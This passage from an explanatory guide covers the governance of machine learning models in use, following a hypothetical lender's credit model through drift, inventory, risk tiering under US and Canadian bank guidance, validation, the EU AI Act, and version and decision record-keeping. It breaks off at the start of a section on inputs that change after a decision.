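# Governing machine learning models in use: versions, monitoring, retirement, fairness review and explanation

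## Why a deployed model needs more than ordinary IT governance

Model governance is the set of internal controls that an organisation applies to the machine learning models it uses. A model is a program that turns inputs into a prediction or score. Developers choose a method and a collection of past cases, and a training procedure fits the model's rule to those cases. Lenders, employers, insurers, hospitals and benefit agencies use such models to decide, or to help staff decide, who gets a loan, an interview, a policy, a treatment or a payment. Most of these organisations already govern their information technology. They restrict who can log in, test software before release and keep backups. A model needs these controls too, but it can still give bad answers when all of them are in place.

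The provider, which develops and supplies an AI system, often shares responsibility for it with the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. A hospital that buys a triage tool is only a deployer, but it may still have to answer for a model whose training data it has never seen.

### What IT governance controls and assumes

*FISCAM* (2026), a manual used by auditors of US federal agencies, sets out ordinary IT controls in detail. It comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, and it groups the controls into six categories. Access controls limit who can read or alter data and programs. Segregation of duties keeps any one person from controlling every critical stage of a process. Configuration management requires staff to authorise, document, test and independently review each change to a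 system. Contingency planning covers outages and recovery, security management sets the overall security programme, and business process controls govern the input, processing and output of individual transactions.

GAO uses "accuracy" narrowly to mean that a system records data about transactions, events and balances properly and on time. If a loan applicant states an income of $40,000 and the system stores and processes $40,000, the record is accurate. The definition does not cover whether the resulting estimate of the applicant's risk is any good.

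These controls rest on the assumption that software does what its specification says until someone changes it. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, traces this assumption to the traditional software development lifecycle, in which the code fully determines how a system behaves and testers can check the code against written requirements. Where the assumption holds, an organisation can control a system's behaviour by controlling changes to it. It can test a payroll program, lock it down and watch for tampering. Payroll programs do go out of date, for instance when a tax rate changes, but the rate is stored in a known place and anyone can look up the correct one. The weight a credit model gives to a missed student loan payment can also go out of date, and no published table lists the correct value.

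### Where a learned model breaks the assumption

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Its model estimates the probability that each applicant will default, and the lender approves those whose predicted risk is below 10 percent. Training on records of past loans produced the rule that links income, existing debts and payment history to that probability, and nobody at the lender wrote it.

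Alenezi writes a system's configuration as *c* = (*k*, *d*, *f*, *θ*, *p*, *e*), where *k* is the code, *d* the data at a given moment, *f* the definitions of the input variables, *θ* the trained model's parameters, *p* any prompts (for systems that use a language model) and *e* the computing environment. Behaviour is a function *B*(*c*) of the whole configuration, so it can change even when *k* is frozen. The useful unit for governance is therefore the version, meaning one fixed combination of trained model, data processing, settings and decision threshold. If the lender moves its threshold from 10 to 9 percent, it has a new version even though the code is unchanged.

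A model can also become wrong without being modified, because of drift, which is a change over time in the input data or in how inputs relate to outcomes. US credit files recently went through a large change of this kind. The federal government paused student loan payments during the pandemic, and servicers did not report missed payments to credit bureaus until October 2024, twelve months after payments resumed. In *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Daniel Mangrum and Crystal Wang of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the median score of borrowers who had been behind, but not in default, rose from 501 to 575 in a year because the pause marked their overdue loans as current. By the end of the reporting gap, 9.7 million borrowers held more than $250 billion in delinquent student debt.

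When reporting resumed, the student loan delinquency rate jumped from below 1 percent to nearly 8 percent, according to Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble*. Liberty Street Economics had estimated from 2016–2019 data that a newly reported delinquency of 90 days or more lowers a borrower's credit score by an average of 87 points if the score was below 620 beforehand, and by 171 points if it was 760 or higher. *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reported about 3.6 million new defaults over two quarters. More than three-quarters of those borrowers had been current or had owed no student loan payment in 2019, so their older records gave little indication that they would default.

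A given credit score meant something different in 2023 than it had in 2019, and in early 2025 millions of scores changed at once. A lender whose model uses credit scores could have had every access log, uptime report and release record in perfect order throughout. The New York Fed researchers studied scores, not lenders' models, so they measured how much this input changed but not how many lending decisions went wrong as a result.

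A payroll program that underpays one employee in twenty has a bug, but a credit model makes errors even when it works as intended, because it estimates probabilities. Suppose a lender approves 6,000 of its 10,000 applicants, with an average default risk of 4 percent, and refuses the other 4,000, with an average risk of 20 percent. About 240 of the approved borrowers will default, and about 3,200 of the refused applicants would have repaid. None of these outcomes alone shows that the model is broken. Someone has to judge its quality across many decisions and choose what level of error is acceptable.

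The errors may fall unevenly across groups. The model's estimates could be correct on average across all 10,000 applicants, but 5 percentage points too high for one group of 2,000 and 1.25 points too low for the other 8,000. An applicant in the smaller group with a true risk of 6 percent would then score 11 percent and be refused, while one in the larger group with a true risk of 11 percent would score 9.75 percent and get a loan. If the groups differ by race, sex, age or another protected attribute (a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination), the lender may have a legal problem as well as an unfair model. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, listed harmful bias among the problems that earlier risk frameworks could not adequately manage. NIST is now revising the document.

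Finally, nobody may be able to say why the model gave a particular answer, because training can spread the basis for one score over hundreds of inputs and their interactions. Updates add to the difficulty. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe cases where the current version gives a different output from its predecessor on the same input, and even expert users cannot explain the difference. A loan officer who has learned over two years when to trust the score may find that this experience no longer applies after an overnight retraining. The officer may have no explanation because nobody recorded one or because it sits in documentation the officer cannot access. An available explanation may also be useless to the officer, such as an engineer's note that retraining shifted the weights. The paper makes a philosophical argument with a medical illustration and does not measure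 how often this happens.

### From technical debt to machine learning operations

Engineers met these problems before most risk managers did. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that teams could build and launch a machine learning system fairly quickly and cheaply, but then found it difficult and expensive to maintain. They borrowed the term "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 for the future cost of shortcuts in software. They argued that machine learning systems carry all the usual debts, plus others that engineers cannot find by reading the code.

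One such debt is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the lender adds or drops an input and retrains, the weight on every other input may shift, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. Another debt comes from inputs that someone else controls. Suppose a data supplier has been miscalculating applicants' debts for years, and the lender's model has been fitted to the wrong figures. If the supplier corrects the error without telling the lender, the model's predictions get worse even though the data are now more accurate. Machine learning code might also make up at most 5 percent of a mature system that relies on general-purpose packages, with the rest moving data in and out.

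The paper records what experienced engineers had seen and contains no controlled comparison. Sculley and colleagues conceded that technical debt gives teams no strict measure to track over time. The paper was still influential. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) traces its influence through the ML Test Score to the discipline of machine learning operations (MLOps). The ML Test Score is a readiness checklist with, by Alenezi's count, 28 tests of data, model, infrastructure and monitoring.

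MLOps also grew out of DevOps, the practice of joining software development and operations teams that had worked apart. *SecMLOps* (2026) dates DevOps to a 2008 initiative by Patrick Debois. MLOps extends it to data and models. Teams keep versions of datasets and trained models alongside the code, automate retraining and monitor the system in use. In consumer lending, *PDx* (2025) describes a cycle in which newly trained models that predict loan default are tested against the one in service and replace it if they do better. For products that use large language models, a newer branch called LLMOps adds versioning and testing of prompts and document collections.

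MLOps supplies many of the tools and processes that governance needs, but it does not cover everything. For *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) worked with a Swedish consortium that included Volvo, hospitals and the national tax agency. They found that most MLOps frameworks stop once a model is in service and under technical monitoring. The frameworks do not cover how staff use the model's output, or whether the result is lawful or worthwhile. The paper also cites a review that found monitoring mostly covered speed, accuracy and drift, with little on fairness or privacy. The highest level of the Microsoft maturity scale it adopts is a fully automated system that retrains itself continuously. A lender could reach that level without anyone asking whether the latest version treats applicants fairly. The benefit of MLOps is also not well measured. Alenezi judges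 the direction of the change in practice to be well established, but its size insufficiently quantified.

### The lender's model through its lifecycle

The model lifecycle consists of design, review, deployment, monitoring, change and retirement. The lender's IT staff have a familiar list of checks for each stage, but every list is missing a question.

At the design stage, IT checks cover requirements, budget and permission to use the data, but not whether past loans can represent future applicants. The lender knows who repaid among the people it approved, but not whether those it refused would have repaid. Once the model selects applicants, it also shapes the data used for its next training, which Sculley and colleagues call a direct feedback loop. With conventional software, a company can usually predict what it will get once it has fixed the requirements, whereas Jönsson and colleagues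 describe a machine learning project as a bet that only testing on data can settle. The lender should therefore decide in advance what result would make it abandon the project.

A review of ordinary software ends in a pass or a fail. Before a model can be reviewed, somebody must decide how well it has to perform, on which cases and for which groups of applicants. Even then, a pass is a statistical judgement. If the lender tests on 1,000 past loans and the true default rate is 5 percent, the number of defaults will range from about 37 to 63 in most samples by chance alone, so the test cannot reliably tell a 5 percent portfolio from a 6 percent one. Alenezi therefore defines a sound test as one in which the probability of accepting an unacceptable version does not exceed a level fixed beforehand.

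When a credit model goes live, IT staff confirm that they have installed the right build and can roll it back. They would not normally ask who else will use the score. The collections department may use it to decide whom to call first, and marketing may start using it to pick customers for offers. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. If the model's owners later improve it, they can disrupt work that they did not know depended on it.

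A dashboard can show that a deployed system answered every request within a second, but not whether the answers were right. The lender cannot find that out quickly, because a loan approved in December may take a year or more to default. Sculley and colleagues argued that when the world keeps changing, testing before release is not enough, and the system's behaviour must also be monitored live.

When a lender updates a credit model, it needs the usual sign-offs for a change request, but it also needs to know which applicants will get a different decision and whether the old threshold still fits. Suppose the lender declines applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 10 percent. If the retrained model's scores run two points higher, the lender will now decline applicants who used to score between 8 and 10 percent, even though nobody intended to tighten the lending standard.

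IT staff can retire a model by shutting down the server and revoking the passwords, but if a refused applicant complains months later, the lender will need the old version, or at least good records of it, to account for the decision. Withdrawing a data source carries a similar risk. Sculley and colleagues imagine a company that switches to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model as an input. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails because it still relies on them for some products.

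### The controls in order

The first control is a model inventory, a list of every model with its owner, purpose, risk tier, version and status. Validation, a critical check by people independent of the developers, comes next, followed by formal approval. Banks have long worked this way under supervisors' guidance on model risk. Fairness review starts before approval and continues for as long as the model is in use. From the first live decision, the organisation monitors the model, records which version produced each outcome, and prepares explanations for the people affected. When monitoring results or business needs require a new version, the organisation uses change control to decide how much of the earlier review to repeat. Eventually, it follows a retirement procedure to take the model out of service and settle what happens to its records, its data and the systems that depend on it.

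## Listing, ranking and approving models

Bank supervisors have written the most detailed guidance on how to list and check models, and most of the method would also work in a hospital or a benefits agency. The main US document is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued in April with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. Canadian banks and insurers are preparing for *Guideline E-23* (2025), which their federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), will put into effect on 1 May 2027.

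### The inventory, field by field

OSFI gives the most precise list of what belongs in an inventory. It expects an institution to record six items for every model it finds, and eleven more for each model whose risk is more than negligible. The hypothetical lender's entry for its credit model might look like this:

| Field | The lender's entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Model ID | CR-014 | Links the entry to logs, reviews and complaints |
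| Name, features and use | Personal loan model; estimates the chance of default within 12 months | Tells non-specialists what the model is for |
| Risk rating | High | Determines how much review the model gets |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending | Is accountable for use and performance |
| Developer | Credit analytics team | Can explain the design |
| Origin | In-house | Vendor models need different checks |
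| Version | 4.2, with a 10 percent threshold | Identifies the exact combination in use |
| Deployment date | 2 March 2026 | Shows when this version began making decisions |
| Reviewer | Validation team | Checked the model independently |
| Approver | Model risk committee | Accepted the remaining risk |
| Dependencies | Uses a vendor's income estimate; sends scores to collections | Shows what a change or failure would affect |
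| Data sources | Application form, credit bureau file | Helps staff trace a data problem |
| Approved uses | Unsecured personal loans up to $25,000 | Sets the limits of the approval |
| Limitations | No repayment data on refused applicants | Warns users where the model is weak |
| Last review | February 2026 | Shows how old the evidence is |
| Monitoring status | Within limits; one exception open | Flags known trouble |
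| Next review | February 2027 | Stops the review from lapsing |

According to this entry, the collections department uses the scores, but the committee approved the model only for lending decisions. Either collections stops using them, or somebody checks whether a score built for new applicants also works for borrowers who have missed payments.

The inventory also helps find risks that several models share. If five models rely on the same credit bureau score, an event like the return of student loan reporting affects all five at once, and a search of the data sources field would identify those models.

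The 2011 guidance suggested recording how long each model was expected to remain valid, and listing a variant separately if it needed its own validation. In SR 26-2, the agencies describe inventories as common industry practice and ask only for enough information to understand the models' risks, individually and together.

### What counts as a model

To build the list, the lender has to decide which of its tools are models. The US agencies now define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A formula that divides an applicant's debts by income therefore doesn't count as a model, nor does a rule that refuses anyone under 18.

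A spreadsheet that multiplies income, debts and missed payments by weights from a regression is harder to classify. It estimates risk, but the agencies do not define "complex", so two banks could reasonably reach different answers. The 2011 definition did not contain that word, and it also covered methods whose inputs were expert judgements, as long as the output was a number.

OSFI defines a model more broadly, as any use of assumptions or statistical techniques, including machine learning, that processes input data to generate results. A result can be a paragraph of text. When institutions asked for a narrower definition, OSFI replied that it had kept the definition broad on purpose. Staff survey the organisation for models, decide which ones carry more than negligible risk, give those a provisional rating and enter them in the inventory. Models with negligible risk need only the six basic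 items, and OSFI expects a robust process for approving and tracking these exemptions.

Some tools never reach this triage. Business staff build spreadsheets outside IT's process for new software, so no release record exists. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that such home-made applications were particularly prone to model risk. The agencies' 2026 wording excludes only the simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, though a hurried reader might think it exempts all spreadsheets.

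Organizations miss vendor tools when listing their models because the purchasing department buys a product that happens to contain a model. A lender may think of its identity-checking service as software, although it returns a fraud score. A supplier can also add a predictive feature in a routine update after the purchase review.

General-purpose assistants are harder still to find, because an employee can open a chatbot in a browser without buying or installing anything. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether banks can account for browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices and consumer tools used outside the company network. A survey of which models staff use will probably miss these, because few people think of a chatbot as a model. It helps if the lender starts from decisions instead, taking a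 sample of refused applications and tracing everything that influenced each one, including any summary that an underwriter pasted from an assistant.

OSFI declined to exempt uses such as summarising documents with ChatGPT and left institutions to rate each application by its risk. The same assistant could be rated negligible risk for drafting marketing emails and high risk for summarising applicants' bank statements for underwriters.

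### Ranking three models under SR 26-2

The US agencies separate how easily a model can go wrong from how much it would matter if it did. The first, inherent risk, rises with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and weaknesses in its data. The second, materiality, depends on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much weight the model's output carries in business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a qualitative judgement about what the model is used for, and models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements generally rank higher. A bank then judges the overall risk by considering inherent risk in light of materiality. The agencies do not prescribe a formula or a number of tiers.

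The lender's credit model scores high on every factor. If the lender approves 6,000 loans a month at an average of $10,000, the model influences $60 million of new lending a month. It has hundreds of inputs, and its developers have no data on how refused applicants would have repaid. It therefore needs full validation and approval by a senior committee.

At the other end is a model that predicts next month's applications from past seasons so that managers can plan shifts. It is simple, and an error leads to some overtime. The lender can call it immaterial, which under SR 26-2 may mean only identifying it, watching its performance and noting what would make it material. It would become material, for example, if the finance department used the forecast to decide how much to borrow. The exposure would grow and the purpose would become more important, even if the model stayed the same.

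The third model is harder to rank. It predicts which borrowers in arrears would start paying again if the lender cut their instalments, and it selects 200 of them a month for an offer. Inherent risk is high because the lender has made such offers for only a year. Exposure is small because the borrowers selected each month owe a combined $2 million. The model's purpose is moderately important because it helps control credit losses. A middle tier seems right given the risk to the lender's finances, but a borrower whom the model wrongly passes over may default.

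SR 26-2 gives little help with that last point, because the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, and the examples included damage to a bank's reputation. OSFI also defines model risk in financial terms, but it includes customer impact among its rating factors. A US lender that wants its tiers to reflect harm to borrowers can add the same factor, and leaving it out would be hard to justify for a model used to decide who gets relief.

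### Validation, step by step

Validation starts with conceptual soundness, or whether the design suits its purpose. Validators examine the choice of method, the assumptions, the data and the developers' own tests. They may compare the model with a simpler alternative, or change one input slightly and see how the output changes. If an extra $10 of monthly debt moved an applicant's predicted risk from 6 to 14 percent, the model would probably be unstable. For machine learning models, a theoretical justification may not exist. The agencies accept that it may be more practical to compare these models with others or to use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction.

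Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. In its stricter form, back-testing, validators use a period that played no part in development and wait as long as the prediction covers. Suppose the lender tests the model on 6,000 loans with an average predicted risk of 4 percent. It expects 240 defaults, and chance alone would usually keep the number between about 210 and 270. It finds 245, which looks fine. But among the 900 borrowers with predicted risks of 8 to 10 percent, it expected about 81 defaults and finds 110, a rate of 12 percent. The model was too pessimistic about safer borrowers and too optimistic about riskier ones, and the errors nearly cancelled out in the total. The lender has been approving a group whose actual default rate is above its 10 percent limit. (The range assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so the true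 range is wider.)

One test is rarely enough, as the Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out in 2011, because some tests check whether a model ranks cases correctly and others check whether its estimates are right. A model could rank every applicant correctly while estimating each risk at half its true value. If the lender approved the 6,000 applicants with the lowest estimated risk, the error would not change who got a loan. If it instead approved everyone with an estimated risk below 10 percent, it would lend to people with a true risk of almost 20 percent.

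Validators also check the monitoring plan before the model goes live. The plan should state what staff will measure and how often, which results require action, and who has to act. For the credit model, validators would ask how the lender intends to detect problems during the year or more before defaults show up.

All of this depends on effective challenge, the supervisors' term for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The 2011 guidance said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 keeps the idea in slightly different words, and the agencies add that the rigour of the review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation. A small lender could therefore use a data scientist who did not work on the model, or hire an outside reviewer. Relying on the model's users would be a mistake because, as the 2011 guidance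 observed, they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a sales manager with a lending target has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people. The best evidence of influence is a record of models that the organisation changed or rejected after a review.

The approver then decides whether the model is suitable for its intended use and confirms its risk rating. OSFI allows approval despite known weaknesses if the institution puts safeguards in place or justifies the use. In the lender's case, the committee might approve the model only for applicants with predicted risks below 8 percent and send applicants in the next band to an underwriter until the developers fix the estimates.

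SR 26-2 allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete, for example when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. If a sudden change in credit files made the lender's current model unreliable, the lender might use a replacement on loans under $5,000 for 60 days, with a person checking every refusal. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can become permanent unnoticed. The 2011 guidance explicitly called for deadlines on the outstanding validation work.

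### Models whose code or data the vendor withholds

A deployer that buys a model may receive neither the code nor the training data. The US agencies acknowledge this but still expect the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. OSFI takes a stricter tone. When institutions asked what to do about vendors that refuse to share documentation, OSFI made no allowance and said each institution has to obtain enough to meet its own needs. It also refused a grace period for validating vendors' updates after deployment, although an institution may set an exceptions policy for limited and specific uses.

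The lender can test a sealed model from the outside. It first asks the vendor for test results, known limitations and a description of the population in the training data. A score developed on credit card customers may not suit people seeking car loans. Next, it sends the vendor several thousand old applications, with the repayment outcomes removed, and compares the returned scores with whether the borrowers repaid. The loans should be more recent than the vendor's training data. Otherwise, the model may have been trained on the same loans and look more accurate than it is. The lender can then change one input at a time to see how the score changes, and compare the results with those of its own model or a credit bureau score.

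These tests can show that a model predicts well for the lender's customers, but they show much less about why. They also apply only to the version tested, so the lender should seek a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes. It should also have a fallback in case the vendor withdraws the product. If the vendor uses another company's model inside its own, OSFI expects the review to cover that model too.

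### How the 2011, 2026 and Canadian frameworks differ

| | SR 11-7 (2011–2026) | SR 26-2 (April 2026) | E-23 (from May 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks, in proportion to their model use | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to size and risk |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use | Depends on the risk rating |
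| Inventory | Detailed suggestions | Enough to understand the risks | 17 listed fields |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included |
| Status | Guidance that examiners often treated as binding | Not enforceable | The supervisor's stated expectations |

The exclusion in SR 26-2 covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The guidance still applies to other machine learning models, including credit models like the lender's. The size limit will probably matter more. The FDIC's earlier version generally did not apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, so the limit has risen thirtyfold, to $30 billion. The hypothetical lender would hold less than $4 billion even if it kept every loan for five years. Banks below the limit may still find the guidance relevant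 if they rely heavily on complex models.

The agencies also state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. Davis Polk, another law firm, calls this a deliberate break with the past, when examiners treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law.

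Supporters of the change think the old approach took too much work for what it achieved. A bank with 300 models had to review each one every year, even if most of them did low-stakes work such as forecasting staffing. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, notes that the agency had already told community banks they did not need to validate models annually. The exclusion of generative AI has a similar rationale. Methods designed for numerical estimates do not transfer easily to a system that writes a different answer each time. The American Banker article, though critical overall, acknowledges that rigid use of SR 11-7 was slowing careful adoption.

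It objects that the agencies removed the old framework for these systems without replacing it. It recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on risk models that underestimated how losses would move together and received too little independent challenge. Flexibility also shifts work to the bank. ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook* notes that institutions will have to explain and defend their choices. Some politicians want firmer supervision in general. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

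Other supervisors have since filled part of the gap. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework that its examiners may use, mainly for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, their authority and the degree of human oversight. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could therefore rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) stresses that the framework creates no requirements for banks.

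The main question is whether banks will pay for careful validation when skipping it brings no immediate penalty. They have more reason to look for errors that cost them money than for errors that harm applicants, such as refusing people who would have repaid. Giving banks flexibility over the depth and timing of reviews is easier to defend than giving them flexibility over the inventory, since a bank cannot match controls to a model's risk before it knows the model exists. It is too early to tell whether banks have validated less since April.

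### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act ranks systems by their effect on people, regardless of the company's size or the sum at stake. Annex III lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include credit scoring of individuals, risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, decisions on public benefits, and the triage of emergency patients. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. AI is also high-risk when it is used in a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment.

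The lender's credit model is plainly high-risk under these rules, but its forecast of application numbers is not. The lender needs legal advice on the model that selects borrowers for lower instalments, because it may count as assessing creditworthiness. That model could therefore be in the top class in Europe even though its portfolio is small.

An organisation's duties depend on whether it is the provider or the deployer of a system. The provider has most of the duties, even if it paid someone else to develop the system. It must manage risks, prepare technical documentation, test the system and complete a conformity assessment before release. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation. A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, substantially modifying it, or using an ordinary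 system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a lender that used a general-purpose assistant to score applicants could take on the provider's duties even if it had not trained a model itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already in use by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A lender that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as it makes no significant changes to the design. The deployment date and version in its inventory would be important evidence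 of whether the model is exempt.

Some Annex III systems are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, for instance when they perform a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document that judgement before release and register the system in an EU database. The exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, so a credit score would not qualify.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

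Organisations outside banking can use two general frameworks to set up the same controls. One is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system: policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and regular senior management reviews. Unlike the US banking guidance, it also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An outside auditor can certify compliance, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified lender could still have a credit model with a badly placed threshold.

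NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Keeping an inventory is part of the govern function. Mapping means establishing a system's purpose, setting and likely effects, including effects on people who never use it. NIST offers no certificate for the framework. An employer or hospital with no model risk department could start with the framework and borrow the validation steps from the banking guidance, because neither NIST nor ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how accurate a particular model has to be.

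## Keeping records of model versions and decisions

In December 2026, an applicant writes to the lender to dispute a refusal from October 2025. She says one of the debts on her credit file belonged to somebody else. To answer her, the lender has to establish which figures went into the model that day, what score came out, and how the score led to a refusal. It cannot do this from the inventory, which lists version 4.2. That version went live in March 2026, after version 4.1 had scored her application.

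### What it takes to rebuild one decision

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Trained model file | Nobody can compute the score again |
| Code | A different treatment of blank fields can change the score |
| Software libraries and settings | An upgrade may change defaults or rounding |
| Feature definitions (how staff compute each input variable) | "Missed payments" could cover 12 months or 24 |
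| Her input values as they stood that day | Her credit file has changed since |
| Decision threshold | A predicted risk of 9.5 percent passes at 10 and fails at 9 |
| Human override | An underwriter may have reversed the model's result |
| Training-data snapshot | Nobody can check whether bad records shaped the model |
| Approval | The lender cannot show that it had authorised this version for this kind of loan |

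The lender can reproduce her score without the training data, but it needs the data snapshot to investigate a complaint that the model itself was faulty. Retraining is a poor substitute for keeping the model file, because training usually involves random choices and the result may differ each time. Exact retraining is possible, however. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a method for fine-tuning language models (training them further on a customer's own data) in which an auditor repeated all 2,100 tested steps bit for bit. Each step took roughly 9 to 13 percent longer. The extra time may be worthwhile when an outside firm does the training and the lender wants proof that the firm used the agreed data.

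### Registries, hashes and lineage

A model registry has one entry for each version of a model, with that version's files or links to them, while the inventory has one row for each model.

A version number alone proves little because somebody types it by hand. If an engineer corrects the income calculation and redeploys without changing the number, "4.1" refers to two different programs. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted 524,419 changes to the weight files of 52,227 models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. Only 0.66 percent of the changes appeared in a version identifier in the model's name. Some were probably routine uploads during training, and a bank's registry may track versions more carefully, but if a model's weights changed and its name didn't, anyone who recorded only the name could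 not tell which file they had used.

A content hash shows whether a model file has changed. It is a short string computed from every byte of the file, and changing a single byte produces a different string. If the hash of the archived file matches the one in the registry, the file is the same. The hash does not reveal what a changed file used to contain, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*, so the lender has to keep the file too. The scoring service should also compute the hash of the file it has loaded and write it into each decision record. Otherwise the lender has a record only of the version it meant to use, which may not be the one used to refuse the applicant.

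Data versioning does the same job for tables. The lender either saves a fixed copy of the training data or keeps a history of every change, so that staff can read the table as it stood on a past date. Lineage, the record of which data, code and approvals produced a version, links all these pieces. The registry entry for version 4.1 could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

| Field | Entry |
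|---|---|
| Version | CR-014 / 4.1, retrained from 4.0 on newer loans |
| Trained model file | Hash 7b1e…c94a |
| Code | Scoring repository, commit 3fa92d1 |
| Software environment | Container image, hash e07d…51b8; 64-bit arithmetic |
| Training data | Loans made 2021–2023, outcomes to December 2024; snapshot hash 52fc…08d3 |
| Feature definitions | Set 17, with 212 features |
| Outside inputs | Credit bureau file; vendor's income estimate, release 2025.1 |
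| Threshold | Approve below 10 percent predicted risk |
| Test evidence | Validation report VR-0231 |
| Approval | Model risk committee, 12 March 2025, for unsecured personal loans up to $25,000 |
| In service | 1 April 2025 to 2 March 2026 |

(A container image is a file that packages a program with the exact libraries it runs on.) The decision log then holds one line per application. The applicant's line, broken up here for legibility, might read:

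```
time=2025-10-14T10:32:07Z  application=A-118204
version=CR-014/4.1  model_hash=7b1e…c94a  feature_set=17
inputs={monthly_income: 4100, monthly_debt: 1890,
        missed_payments_12m: 2, … 209 more}
bureau_file_received=2025-10-14T10:31:58Z
predicted_risk=0.11327418  threshold=0.10  model_result=refuse
reviewer=U-37  override=none  final_result=refuse
```

Staff find the line by application number, load the container image, check the hashes and feed in the stored inputs. If the model returns 11.3 percent again, they have the right version. They can then subtract the disputed debt, say $640 a month, and rescore the application. If the result is 7.9 percent, the lender refused her because of the wrong entry. If it is 10.8 percent, the lender would have refused her anyway and can show her the evidence.

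The links between files matter as much as the files themselves. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records of language-model agents developing trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor looked for specific pieces of evidence in each record, with the same number of lookups each time. When the files were ordered by workflow stage and linked to one another, it found all the evidence and could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were unordered, it found 43 percent of the evidence and could replay none of the decisions. A human auditor with more time would presumably do better, but would still have to search through the unordered files.

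Many organisations have no such system. Jönsson and colleagues use Microsoft's maturity scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Central tracking of models appears at level 2, and full traceability only at level 3. A company at level 1 can therefore have automated software builds and still keep its models in a data scientist's folder.

The log can also be trusted only as far as the people who can edit it. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes anchoring every data flow and decision to a verifiable ledger. A lender can get much of the benefit more simply by using storage that allows additions but no edits and having another department keep a daily hash of the log.

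The lender should practise rebuilding old decisions before anyone complains. If it picks 20 at random and rebuilds them all, up to about 14 percent of its decisions could still be impossible to rebuild (at 95 percent confidence). If it picks 60 at random and rebuilds them all, that limit falls to about 5 percent.

### Inputs that change after the decision

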